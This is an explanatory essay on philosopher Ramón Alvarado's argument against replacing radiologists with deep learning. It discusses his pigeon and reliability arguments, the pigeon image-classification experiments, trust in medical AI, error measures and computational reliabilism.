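# Ramón Alvarado on replacing radiologists with deep learning: pigeons, error and trust in medical AI

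## What Alvarado argues and the forecast he answers

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "we should stop training radiologists", the doctors who interpret medical images. He expected AI to outperform them within five years. In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (2022), the philosopher Ramón Alvarado replies that even if AI reads scans more accurately and cheaply than doctors, that is not enough reason to replace them. He also argues that nobody has yet shown AI to be reliable in the way medicine requires.

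Alvarado is a philosopher of computation at the University of Oregon who works on computer simulation, machine learning and the ethics of both. This account of his article is based on its abstract, his other papers and public statements, and other authors' reports of it.

Hinton made the remark at the conference Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He said a radiologist was like the cartoon coyote who has run off the edge of the cliff and hasn't looked down yet. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The teaching site MRI Questions quotes him as saying this would happen because "it's going to get a lot more experience." Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that Hinton sounded confident and that nobody on stage objected.

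Gans also separates two claims that Hinton combined: a prediction that AI will take over diagnosis from images, and a prescription that people should stop training radiologists. The prescription depends on many things that a computer scientist has no special knowledge of. Hinton soon softened his position in an interview with the writer Siddhartha Mukherjee for an article in *The New Yorker*, which IDWick (2017) quoted in *Interesting New Yorker article about Deep-Learning, Medicine and Radiology*, a thread on a radiologists' forum. He said that radiologists will move on from "perceptual things that could probably be done by a highly trained pigeon" to more cognitive work. In 2025 he conceded that he had been wrong about the timing, though not the direction, and said he had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie reported in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

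### What a radiologist does and what a network does

Radiologists detect, describe and classify findings in medical images mainly by looking, as Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) explain in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*. But what they see depends on what they know. In *Premature Autopsy*, the physician Robert Wachter remembers a chest radiologist from the early years of AIDS, when a lung infection common in AIDS patients might appear only as a smudge on the film. The radiologist would call an X-ray normal if told that the patient was a straight man of 50, but would diagnose the infection from the same X-ray if told that he was a gay man of 26.

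Radiologists also compare a scan with older ones, often from different kinds of machine, and they have to look for everything at once. For example, the radiologist Angela Lignelli-Dipple told Mukherjee that someone looking for the clot behind a stroke must also notice the small bleed elsewhere that would make a clot-dissolving drug disastrous. Gans reports that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. They spend much of the rest supervising examinations, talking to the treating doctors and teaching.

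A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple computing units that learns a task, such as classifying images, from examples. A scan goes in as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result, until the last layer produces a probability, say 0.8 for "malignant". The weights start out arbitrary, and so do the answers. Training means running the program on many images that experts have labelled, measuring how far each answer is from the label, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Nobody writes a rule for what a tumour looks like. This method of training is called "deep learning".

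Around the time of Hinton's forecast, a neural network that classified photographs of skin impressed people. Sebastian Thrun and two students at Stanford built it using nearly 130,000 images that dermatologists had sorted into almost 2,000 diseases. They then tested it on about 14,000 images, which it had to sort into three classes. According to IDWick's extracts from Mukherjee, it got 72% right, while two board-certified dermatologists got 66%.

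Those percentages measure accuracy, the share of all cases that a reader, human or machine, classifies correctly. Accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. If 10 scans in 1,000 show cancer, a program that clears everybody is 99% accurate but finds no cancer. Researchers therefore also report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader flags (here zero), and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader clears (here 100%).

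Good scores on one test may not carry over to the next hospital. A network has to generalise, which means performing correctly on new cases and not just remembering the training cases. To be reliable, it must also tend to give correct results across the conditions in which people will use it. *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, a 2022 University of Oregon piece about Alvarado, describes a well-known failure in which a network that correctly told wolves from huskies in photographs was relying on whether there was snow in the background. It would presumably fail on a husky in snow, but its correct answers did not reveal this. Philosophers call the underlying condition epistemic opacity, which means that the users of a process cannot inspect or follow the steps that matter.

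### The pigeon argument and the reliability argument

Alvarado has two arguments against replacement. The pigeon argument, put into steps, runs like this:

1. People who favour replacing radiologists assume that deep neural networks are more accurate than radiologists, cost less and have more predictive power.
2. Suppose all of this were true of a pigeon. We would still lack sufficient reason to trust the pigeon in a medical setting in the way these people propose to trust the networks.
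3. If these considerations are insufficient for the pigeon, they are insufficient for AI.
4. So accuracy, low cost and predictive power do not give us sufficient reason to trust AI enough to replace radiologists.

*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015) describes how pigeons learned to classify breast cancer images, but the argument would also work with an imaginary bird. If three facts are enough to justify trust, they must be enough in every case where they hold. A single case where they hold but trust is still unwarranted therefore shows that they are not enough. A defender of AI can reply that a network has other virtues that a bird lacks. That may be true, but it adds a further reason to the list and so concedes that the original ones were not enough. A more stubborn defender could reject step 2 and say that they would happily trust the pigeon.

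The reliability argument goes after the evidence:

1. We expect a certain level of reliability from a medical device before anyone deploys it.
2. Nobody has yet established the reliability of deep neural networks, and establishing it faces fundamental challenges.
3. So we cannot ascribe to these networks the level of reliability that we expect of a medical device.
4. So it is hard to know whether the claims made in favour of replacement are even true.

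In the pigeon argument, Alvarado grants his opponents' claims about performance but denies that they settle the matter. In the reliability argument, he asks how anyone could know that those claims are true. His position is harder to refute than either argument alone because an opponent has to answer both. Someone who thinks only superior accuracy counts, and would therefore trust the pigeon, still has to show that the accuracy will hold up in the clinic, and even with superb evidence of that, they would have to explain why accuracy is enough. In Gans's terms, Alvarado uses the pigeon argument to reject the step from Hinton's prediction to his prescription, and the reliability argument to cast doubt on the prediction.

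Alvarado concludes that "we have no good reasons to advocate replacing radiologists" with deep neural networks. This is much weaker than saying that replacement would always be wrong, because it covers only the reasons people have offered so far, and a better one could still emerge. A hospital could accept the conclusion and still buy software to read scans alongside its radiologists. How much weaker it is depends on what "fundamental" means in the reliability argument. Alvarado writes that reliability has "not yet" been established, which suggests that it could be. But if the challenges are fundamental in the sense that no amount of testing could meet them, the conclusion comes close to ruling out replacement permanently.

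### Trust and reliance

In the abstract, Alvarado describes the trust at stake only as "the kind of trust suggested by Hinton and others". Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from mere reliance, and Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates the difference with two examples. Stan has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month and return at seven, and he plans to rob her house next Monday. He is relying on her to keep to her routine, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Brendan, whose chronic illness has become more painful, goes to see the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years, confident that she will help. He both relies on her and trusts her.

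Many philosophers say that trust differs from reliance in what the trusting person believes about the other's motives. Russell Hardin holds that you trust people when you believe that they take your interests into account because the interests are yours. Annette Baier and Karen Jones make goodwill central to trust. On other accounts, relying on people means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they are obliged to do it, and so having grounds for blame if they don't even try. Hatherley argues that AI meets none of these conditions. It has no motives, and if it missed a fatal disease we would blame the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician. Medical AI can be reliable, and people can rely on it, but they cannot trust it, just as they cannot trust the sun to rise.

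None of this would matter much if AI remained a tool like the stethoscope, whose output a doctor interprets. Hatherley worries that once a system outperforms doctors at diagnosis, they will be obliged to defer to it, and patients who thought they were trusting a person will be relying on a machine.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, raises three objections. One is that Hatherley has looked only at accounts of trust between persons. Mark Coeckelbergh's account also covers artificial agents. On his account, calling such an agent trustworthy just means believing that it will do what it is supposed and expected to do. Another objection is that trust does not create obligations at all. Mainz imagines a Jehovah's Witness who will survive surgery only with a transfusion from his daughter. He refuses, and trusts his doctor not to tell his atheist wife that the option existed. The doctor keeps quiet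 and the man dies. Mainz thinks the man's trust did not put the doctor under a moral obligation to say nothing. Hatherley could answer that the obligation existed but something weightier overrode it, and the point about motives would hold either way.

The objection that matters for radiology is that medical AI doesn't need to be trustworthy. Mainz writes that complaining about its lack of trustworthiness is like complaining that your vintage sports car doesn't love you back. On this view, we mostly care that the outputs are accurate and the performance consistent, and if an algorithm consistently does better than doctors, all things considered, then doctors ought to follow it. This seems right for reading scans, but Alvarado says nobody has established that the algorithms do perform consistently better.

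A thinner notion of trust also fits the replacement debate rather well. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), a paper on clinical training, follows Andrea Ferrario and colleagues in describing trust in a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the monitoring and control of what makes it reliable. Replacing radiologists would be an extreme case, since it would remove the people best placed to notice a mistake.

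### Epistemic trust

Alvarado later took up the question directly and, like Mainz, does not base trust in AI on goodwill. In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2023), he argues that the only appropriate trust for AI is epistemic trust, which we give to something only for its capacity to provide information or knowledge. In *Beyond the algorithm*, a study of AI in radiology and cancer care, Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026) say the advantage of this view is that it lets us set aside talk of care and benevolence and ask whether a system reliably provides information. They also quote his caveat that "whether or not AI can, in fact, be trusted remains an open question".

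Alvarado explains this reasoning most clearly in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023). People design AI for inquiry, where it works on data through operations such as prediction and analysis. Its purpose is therefore to supply knowledge, and we should judge it on that basis. A drug is different because it acts chemically on the body and is usually used in care rather than inquiry.

That contrast matters for a popular defence of opaque AI, which is that AI shouldn't be held to a higher standard than drugs. The ethicist Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works. Alvarado answers that the standard depends on who is talking to whom. A patient may accept a treatment that works for unknown reasons, though many informed patients would not, outside a crisis. A doctor who consults a radiologist is asking a colleague for knowledge,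 and an unexplained association is less acceptable from a colleague.

Hinton has a better version of the defence. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a 2 and asks what makes it a 2. Whatever features people name, he says, he can produce a 2 that has none of them. On this view, everyone, radiologists included, reaches verdicts without knowing exactly how. If that is right, a radiologist's explanation to a colleague is partly made up afterwards. But the colleague can still check it, because the radiologist can point at the shadow and the colleague can look at it and disagree.

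Others respond to opacity by relying on a system's track record. Alvarado puts Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma in this group. Their computational reliabilism holds that external signs of reliability can justify an algorithm's output even when its inner workings can't be seen. Alvarado notes in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* that having good reason to trust a method or a person does not automatically give you reason to trust a new technology derived from it. By that standard, trust in excellent radiologists is not enough reason to trust a network that learned from their labels.

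If the trust in the pigeon argument is epistemic trust, the argument becomes more interesting but harder to defend. If the test were goodwill, the pigeon and AI would both fail it, and Mainz could reply that this doesn't matter. On the epistemic reading, Alvarado must explain why a pigeon that is, by supposition, right more often than the radiologist still isn't a good enough source. The University of Oregon piece suggests that letting computers or pigeons take over devalues human knowledge because neither can explain its thinking as a person can. But that piece is mainly about a different paper of his, on how opaque systems lower people's standing as knowers, so it is only a hint about the pigeon argument. This reason also may not persuade a patient who just wants the tumour found.

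## What the pigeon experiments found and whether the comparison holds

Alvarado's argument would work even if the pigeons were imaginary, but real pigeons have learned to read some medical images. *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, by the pathologist Richard Levenson, the imaging researcher Elizabeth Krupinski and the psychologists Victor Navarro and Edward Wasserman, reports the results. The pigeons did very well with slides of breast tissue but failed completely with breast masses on X-rays, the task popular accounts tend to credit them with.

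### How the birds learned

The researchers kept the pigeons slightly hungry and put each one in a box with a touchscreen. When the bird pecked a white square, an image appeared. After it had pecked the image several times, a blue button and a yellow button appeared on either side, one for benign and the other for malignant. The bird got a food pellet if it chose correctly. Otherwise, the same image came back until it got the answer right.

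Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so a high score on the training images might have come from memory alone. To check, the researchers mixed in images the birds had never seen. The birds got food for these whichever button they pecked, so they couldn't learn the answers during the test.

The birds went from 50% correct on the tissue slides, the rate expected from guessing, to 85% in 15 days. They then got 87% of familiar images and 85% of new ones right, so they had learned something general about what cancerous tissue looks like. But the slides were fairly easy because a pathologist had picked straightforward examples. Each bird also trained on only 24 images at each magnification and was tested on 24 new ones. The birds relied partly on colour and brightness. Four other birds, trained on versions without these cues, also reached 85% in training but averaged only 70% on new images.

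The team then pooled the answers of those four birds. Each image got a score from 0 to 4, the number of birds that had called it malignant. The team measured how well the scores separated malignant from benign images using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area under the curve was between 0.73 and 0.85 for individual birds and 0.99 for the four birds pooled.

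Pooling works like this whenever the birds make different mistakes. Four birds that were each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would reach about 0.97. The bigger problem is that the birds had already trained on all 48 of these images, so the 0.99 is very weak evidence of how a flock would do on a new patient. Levenson and colleagues also call the 0.99 "99% accuracy" in their discussion, but accuracy is a different measure.

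### Specks and masses

The next experiment used mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Four new birds had to judge whether a small piece of a mammogram contained microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. On the first test day they correctly classified 83% of familiar images and 69% of new ones. Over the next four days they averaged 84% and 72%.

Ten radiologists, half of them still in training, had earlier read the same cases. They correctly cleared 97% of the images without deposits but caught only 70% of those with them, an average of about 84%. The birds' 72% on new images is well below that, and they matched it only on images they already knew. The World Economic Forum's *Can pigeons detect breast cancer?* (2015) nevertheless described them as "on par" with these radiologists. Levenson and colleagues point out that the radiologists also had the harder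 job, because they had to search whole images.

In the last experiment, four birds had to tell malignant masses from benign ones, with the correct answers taken from biopsies. After 80 days of training, two birds were getting about 80% of the training images right and the other two about 60%. On the first day of testing with new images, the birds averaged 71% on familiar masses and 50% on new ones. Over the next four days, they averaged 74% and 44%. The researchers concluded that the birds had memorised the training images and learned nothing they could apply to new ones. A panel of radiologists had scored about 80% on these masses.

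The University of Oregon piece about Alvarado is wrong to open with the claim that pigeons can quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays. The pigeons learned slowly, and they memorized the images instead of learning to detect masses. The radiologist Saurabh Jha made a looser version of the same mistake in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Can pigeons replace radiologists?* (2015), where he wrote that pigeons could find cancers in mammograms. They could find only little white specks, which Levenson and colleagues compare to finding seeds on cluttered ground, as pigeons do when they forage.

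The mistake doesn't damage Alvarado's argument; if anything, the real result supports it. Anyone who had tested the two best birds only on the masses they trained with would have wrongly thought they were promising at diagnosis.

More recent experiments show how hard it is to guess what a bird has learned. Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, used ultrasound videos of the heart in which a neural network had marked the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, with a red overlay. Four pigeons learned to tell normal hearts from abnormal ones with the overlay. Without it they couldn't reliably classify even the videos they had trained on, and gradually fading out the red didn't help. Students who had learned the task with the overlay did well without it.

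But pigeons don't always fail this way. Cancer Health describes a 2026 study in which DiGirolamo and his team trained six birds to spot lung nodules on just 12 videos of chest CT scans. The birds showed "considerable transfer" to hazier nodules and to emphysema, which they had not been trained on, according to a passage from the study quoted by the news site Mugglehead.

Levenson and colleagues say they are "not (yet)" proposing that pigeons diagnose patients. They suggest using pigeons in place of doctors for tedious tests of image quality, such as checking how far a hospital can compress its image files. When they compressed the images of tissue slides to about a fifteenth of their size, the birds' accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, but it recovered to 92% after the birds practised on the compressed images.

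### What a good pigeon lacks

Jha's view is that even a pigeon that read scans better than radiologists would lack knowledge of the patient. He imagines an 80-year-old woman with about three years to live, whose MRI shows a small mass in the kidney. Even if the mass is cancer, it probably won't affect how long she lives, and a doctor can tell her not to worry about it. Jha thinks much of a radiologist's value lies in knowing which findings to ignore.

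This is a good reason not to leave the whole job to a bird that only sorts pictures, but a weaker reason to distrust AI in general, because engineers could give a program the woman's age and medical history as well as the scan. A treating doctor could also add that context to the bird's verdict.

Alvarado raised a different problem when he told the University of Oregon that because algorithms do maths, people assume they are "better than other knowers", although nobody can see how they reach their answers. He connects this to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. One example is a man in a hardware store who kindly offers a woman help but insults her by presuming that she is less competent.

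Alvarado's main case is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation who was denied parole based on an algorithm's risk score. Rodriguez, his lawyers and the parole board couldn't see which variables went into the score, so they couldn't work out what was wrong with it or challenge it. Alvarado thinks the decision was unjust, and that the opacity was a separate injustice because it made what people knew about Rodriguez count for less than a score they couldn't examine.

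A radiologist who disagreed with a pigeon would be in a similar position. She could look at the scan again, but the pigeon would give her no reasons to dispute. But the parole case differs in two ways. Some of the opacity there arose because the company that designed the program kept its workings secret, and a law could change that. The prison records also gave people grounds for thinking that the score was wrong, whereas the hypothetical pigeon is right more often than the doctors.

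Alvarado thinks the harm can occur even when an algorithm is better than people and nothing goes wrong. In the University of Oregon's *Pigeons vs. AI*, he says "we shouldn't just care about whether AI would have cognitive limitations". That seems right, but a hospital would have to weigh the harm of lowering radiologists' standing as knowers against the cancers that a better reader would catch.

### Is the pigeon just too odd?

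Most people find the idea of a pigeon in the radiology department funny, and perhaps that is the only reason they refuse to trust it. People have dismissed capable pigeons before. MIT Technology Review's *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer missiles during the Second World War. They learned to peck at targets on aerial photographs, and he planned to strap them into the nose of a warhead. According to Jha, the project ended because nobody took pigeons seriously.

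Changing the example is one way to keep the comedy of pigeons from affecting our judgment. Some researchers have seriously proposed dogs as front-line detectors of prostate cancer and giant African pouched rats as detectors of tuberculosis. Plenty of people would also take a blood test that found breast cancer more accurately and cheaply than any radiologist, even if nobody understood why it worked.

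Alvarado's best reply is that we imagine the blood test as having gone through the usual trials, but we don't imagine the pigeons that way. But if the flock went through the same trials, reading 100,000 scans from dozens of hospitals, taken on old and new machines, and outperformed the radiologists everywhere, refusing to use it would seem rather stubborn.

Much therefore depends on what "more accurate" means when we suppose that the pigeon is more accurate. If it means only that the bird scores higher on some set of test images, Alvarado is clearly right that this isn't enough, but few people who favour replacement would say that it was. If it means that the bird is right more often wherever hospitals use it, we have already assumed that it is reliable. The bird still can't explain itself, but Alvarado then needs that to matter a great deal. His pigeon argument is most convincing when readers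 start to doubt the bird's reliability again, so it is less independent of his other argument than it first appears.

A defender of AI could also consistently reject pigeons and accept networks, on the grounds that networks are better products. Each bird needs its own training, and the birds in the mass experiment ended up with very different scores after identical lessons. Engineers can copy a trained network exactly, run the same scans through it twice, log every answer and give a regulator the same version that hospitals will use.

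Alvarado could accept all this, since it adds to the original three reasons. But copying also has a drawback, because copies of the same network make the same mistakes. Four birds did better than one because their mistakes differed, so pooling the answers of four identical networks gains nothing. Every hospital that uses the network also has the same blind spots.

### Treatments nobody understands

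Alvarado's answer to the example of aspirin was that doctors expect more from a colleague than from a drug. But Alex John London, who raised the example in 2019, argues more broadly that explanations in medicine are often less well supported than the results they are supposed to explain. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century without being sure why it steadies people's moods. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to reject more accurate systems just because they are harder to explain.

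A hard case for this view is a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked people with asthma as lower risk than the general population, because hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment keeps more of them alive. Using the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have put them in great danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk of dying under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. That's fair, but somebody has to notice the difference, which is easier when they can see what the model is using.

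London's view implies that a pigeon with good enough results would be acceptable for the exact task it was tested on. His standard is demanding, since he wants developers to test a system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, compare it with normal care in a trial before deployment, and keep checking it afterwards. He and Alvarado disagree about how much explanation matters, but London's position doesn't support replacing radiologists on the basis of a few good test scores.

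### The double standard

Pigeons may compare badly with radiologists only because we overrate radiologists. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (Mazurowski, 2021) takes up Hinton's point that people can't really say how they reach their judgments. It cites an experiment in which psychologists asked some people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller than 150 metres and others whether it was taller than 25 metres. All of them then estimated its height, and those who had heard the larger number gave estimates almost three times as high.

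Radiologists may not be aware of everything they detect in a scan. Popular Science reports a 2025 study in which DiGirolamo and colleagues found that when radiologists miss a lung nodule and clear the scan, their brains have still detected it unconsciously.

Mazurowski also finds a double standard in performance. People expect AI to match the average radiologist, but about half of radiologists perform below that average and keep working. Hospitals rarely test radiologists on large numbers of cases with known answers. Mazurowski asks whether the better half could keep reading scans while AI that performs at the average replaces the rest, which would raise overall accuracy. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that scientific reasoning from evidence always carries some risk of error, even when only humans do it, so demanding full transparency from AI before trusting it may be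 asking too much.

These are good points against the view that radiologists are transparent and AI is not, but they don't show that AI is reliable. Mazurowski doesn't claim that they do, and he wants AI to be tested rigorously on different patients, scanners and imaging protocols. The obvious way to end the double standard is to test radiologists more rather than AI less. Radiologists can also explain their readings to trainees, which pigeons can't do, and Mazurowski accepts that these explanations, however imperfect, help to train new radiologists.

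A 2026 paper in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* gives another reason for treating AI differently. It builds on Popowicz's *Doctor Knows Best* (2021), which traces doctors' epistemic authority, roughly their claim to be believed on medical questions, to the scientific method behind medical practice. The 2026 paper argues that medical AI uses a different method, since it finds statistically accurate correlations while medicine also looks for causes. As long as medicine does so, the paper concludes, AI cannot be an epistemic authority and should be treated as a tool for doctors.

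The argument fits pigeons very well, since they know nothing about what causes cancer, but it fits radiology less well. A radiologist who says that a mass with a spiky outline is probably malignant is also relying on a correlation, even if she knows some of the biology behind it. Calling something a tool also doesn't settle whether it will replace anyone. Thermometers replaced doctors' practice of judging temperature by touch, even though nobody thinks a thermometer is an authority on fever.

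## Which errors matter and how reliability could be shown

Two readers can have the same accuracy and make very different mistakes. Suppose two readers each review the same 1,000 scans, 10 of which show cancer, and each gets 50 wrong. Both are 95% accurate, but Reader A misses 2 cancers and raises 48 false alarms, while Reader B misses 8 cancers and raises 42 false alarms.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
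|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Flagged scans that really show cancer | 8 of 56 | 2 of 44 |

Accuracy doesn't show the difference because it counts a missed cancer and a needless second scan as one error each. The choice here is easy because Reader A finds six more cancers with six more false alarms. If there were 600 more false alarms, the hospital would have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, which it couldn't do from statistics alone.

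Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that how often a process must be right before we call it reliable depends on the stakes. In their example, which is well known in epistemology, you drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember it being open on Saturdays. If a late deposit would only cost you a small fine, it seems fair to say you know that the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, you ought to check the opening hours first. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect what you should do but not what you know. Either way, a hospital needs better evidence for software that looks for cancer than for software that sorts holiday photos.

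It also matters where the errors fall. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans came from an old machine, and all 48 of Reader A's false alarms were among them. Reader A would then be wrong about nearly half of the old machine's scans and almost none of the others. A hospital with only old machines would be buying a reader advertised as 95% accurate that was right only a little over half the time. Errors could also be concentrated in one group of patients, which is why Schmidt and Blatt want people to look at error rates for different social groups as well as false positives and false negatives.

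### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a network makes no mistakes in testing. Its true error rate could still be above zero, but the test puts an upper limit on it. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is about 5%. So after 300 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n tests without a failure put the 95% limit at about 3/n.

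For missed cancers, n is the number of cancers in the test, not the number of scans. If 10 scans in 1,000 show cancer, a hospital needs about 30,000 scans to collect 300 cancers. Even if the network detected all 300, its true miss rate could still be nearly 1%. To get the same assurance about one scanner or one group of patients, the hospital would need 300 cancers from that scanner or group.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the network will be used on. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that such statistical guarantees no longer hold when the new cases come from a different population. Diseases themselves can change, as when COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms were no longer good indicators of infection.

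Developers can also spoil a test by using it to choose the network. If they try 20 versions and keep the one with the best test score, some of that score is probably luck. Strictly speaking, a test set can be used only once. Performance on the training cases is even weaker evidence. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit its training examples closely and then fail on new ones, much like the pigeons that memorised breast masses. There is no widely accepted mathematical theory of why deep networks generalise when they do.

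### Shortcuts

A network can also pass a fair test for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, it gets the right answers from a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but not always elsewhere. Grote and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies diseases using annotations in the margins of medical images.

For example, suppose staff at one hospital tend to mark the scans of patients who are already seriously ill. A crisp mark in the margin may be easier for a network to learn than a faint shadow in the lung. If the network learns the mark, it will score well on other scans from that hospital, because they have the marks too, but it will do much worse at a hospital that marks its scans differently. Testing it on another 10,000 scans from the first hospital wouldn't reveal the problem and would make people more confident in the network.

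This problem is harder to fix in medicine than in the husky example, because people often don't know which features are part of the disease, whereas everyone knows that snow isn't part of a dog. Grote and colleagues say that outside the textbook cases it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship makes a network more robust or less. The most common explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool networks is that networks detect useful patterns that people can't perceive. Restricting a network to features that radiologists recognise might therefore make it less useful. Developers are left with trial and error, which involves testing the network on data from elsewhere, asking experts, trying to find out which features it uses, and retraining it.

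### Trusting what nobody can follow

Philosophers have argued at length about whether anyone can justifiably rely on an opaque algorithm, and Alvarado has taken part in that debate, though no published reply seems to address his radiology article by name.

The main case for saying yes comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They doubt that looking inside the algorithm will help much. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap showing which parts of a scan led the network to its answer. Why believe the heatmap? The second program may be just as opaque as the first, and may leave out something important. So they turn to computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán had developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It relies on four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

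- Verification and validation. Developers compare the algorithm's results with known solutions and with data from the world.
- Robustness analysis. They check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model.
- A record of past use, including the failures.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field.

This is a much better standard than a single test score. For instance, robustness analysis might well reveal that a network relies on the margins of the images, if someone thought to test it with the margins removed.

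Durán and Jongsma don't think that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. In their example, an algorithm finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the result, so a more reliable algorithm wouldn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma conclude that it is "unlikely and undesirable for algorithms to replace physicians altogether".

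So even prominent defenders of opaque medical AI reject full replacement. But their argument is about weighing risks and patients' values, which is mostly the job of the doctor treating the baby. Radiologists do some of this too, but the argument gives less reason to keep them. Someone who wants to automate only the reading of scans could accept everything Durán and Jongsma say about sepsis.

*Response* (2026), a reply to Durán and Jongsma in the Journal of Medical Ethics, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Alvarado's. It accuses them of lumping different kinds of AI together and of treating any unexplained correlation as a deep problem of opacity. It argues that economists, biostatisticians and epidemiologists already have methods for handling uncertainty and working out causes, and that the ethics of medical AI should concentrate on rigorous validation, openly reported performance and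 accountability. This is sensible advice, though most of it would fit under Durán and Jongsma's own headings. It also doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts, since good statistical methods still need data from the places where people will use the software.

Grote and colleagues raise the more damaging objection that a record of past use and expert judgement are good evidence only if the field already has sound standards for using such software. Machine learning often disrupts those standards. Judges, for example, don't agree on how much weight to give an algorithm's risk score. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it is supposed to provide.

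Schmidt and Blatt also think the theory is wrong about what needs to be reliable. In their view, it is the whole process that leads to someone's belief, including the person reading the screen. Suppose a robot's display labels an object "door, 100%". A novice concludes that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more careful. The same output has led to an unreliable belief for the novice and a reliable one for the more careful reader.

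If they are right, studies of radiologists using AI can't show that AI would be reliable without a radiologist. A radiologist who sees "malignant, 95%" may know that the software is less reliable on scarred lungs, but a family doctor who gets the same result directly may not. Replacing the radiologist changes the process, so somebody would have to test the new process.

### Why 95% can be worthless

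Durán has since expanded the theory in *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), where he sorts the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as low error rates and the ability to cope with new kinds of data. The second is scientific practice, which covers how well the algorithm's design reflects the concepts and theories of its field. The third is social, and includes attempts to replicate results and arguments among researchers about whether to accept them. He also says that a reliable algorithm is one that would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just one with a good track record.

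His main example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs and reported an area under the curve of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested the original result wasn't just memorisation. They also announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán says their network had no scientific merit, because being a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, not on the curve of someone's mouth.

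Durán misreads the network's area under the curve of 0.954 as meaning that it was right about 95% of the time. As with the pooled pigeons, the area under the curve doesn't measure the share of correct answers. The mistake doesn't affect his point, which Alvarado shares, that impressive accuracy alone can't justify trusting an algorithm.

The comparison with the face network also favours radiology much more than it may seem to. Tumours change how tissue looks, and pathologists can check a suspicious finding under the microscope. So although a cancer network may still be using marks in the margin of the image, it has some scientific support that the face network never had.

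Durán doesn't say how to weigh the different kinds of evidence when they conflict, and he thinks the answer will vary from case to case. If a network has superb test scores but many radiologists distrust it, a hospital using his theory would know that both facts are relevant but not which should count for more.

### Alvarado's three challenges

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) names three problems for the theory. The paper became a chapter in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), which Durán co-edited and which also contains his own restatement of the theory.

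The challenge of warrant transmission and reliability-crediting properties concerns how justification passes from the evidence to the algorithm's output. The hypothetical network that relies on the margins shows how this can fail, because it would have learned to rely on the wrong features even if every label in its training data were correct.

Durán compares his indicators with the things that make a microscope reliable, such as the laws of optics, a skilled observer and a community of scientists who can assess the observer's reports. But no theory explains why a deep network's answer should match the patient's disease in the way that optics explains why a microscope's image resembles the specimen. Durán says his indicators either have a property that confers reliability or serve as a means of conferring it. He leaves the nature of that property aside, though a critic could fairly ask him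 to explain it.

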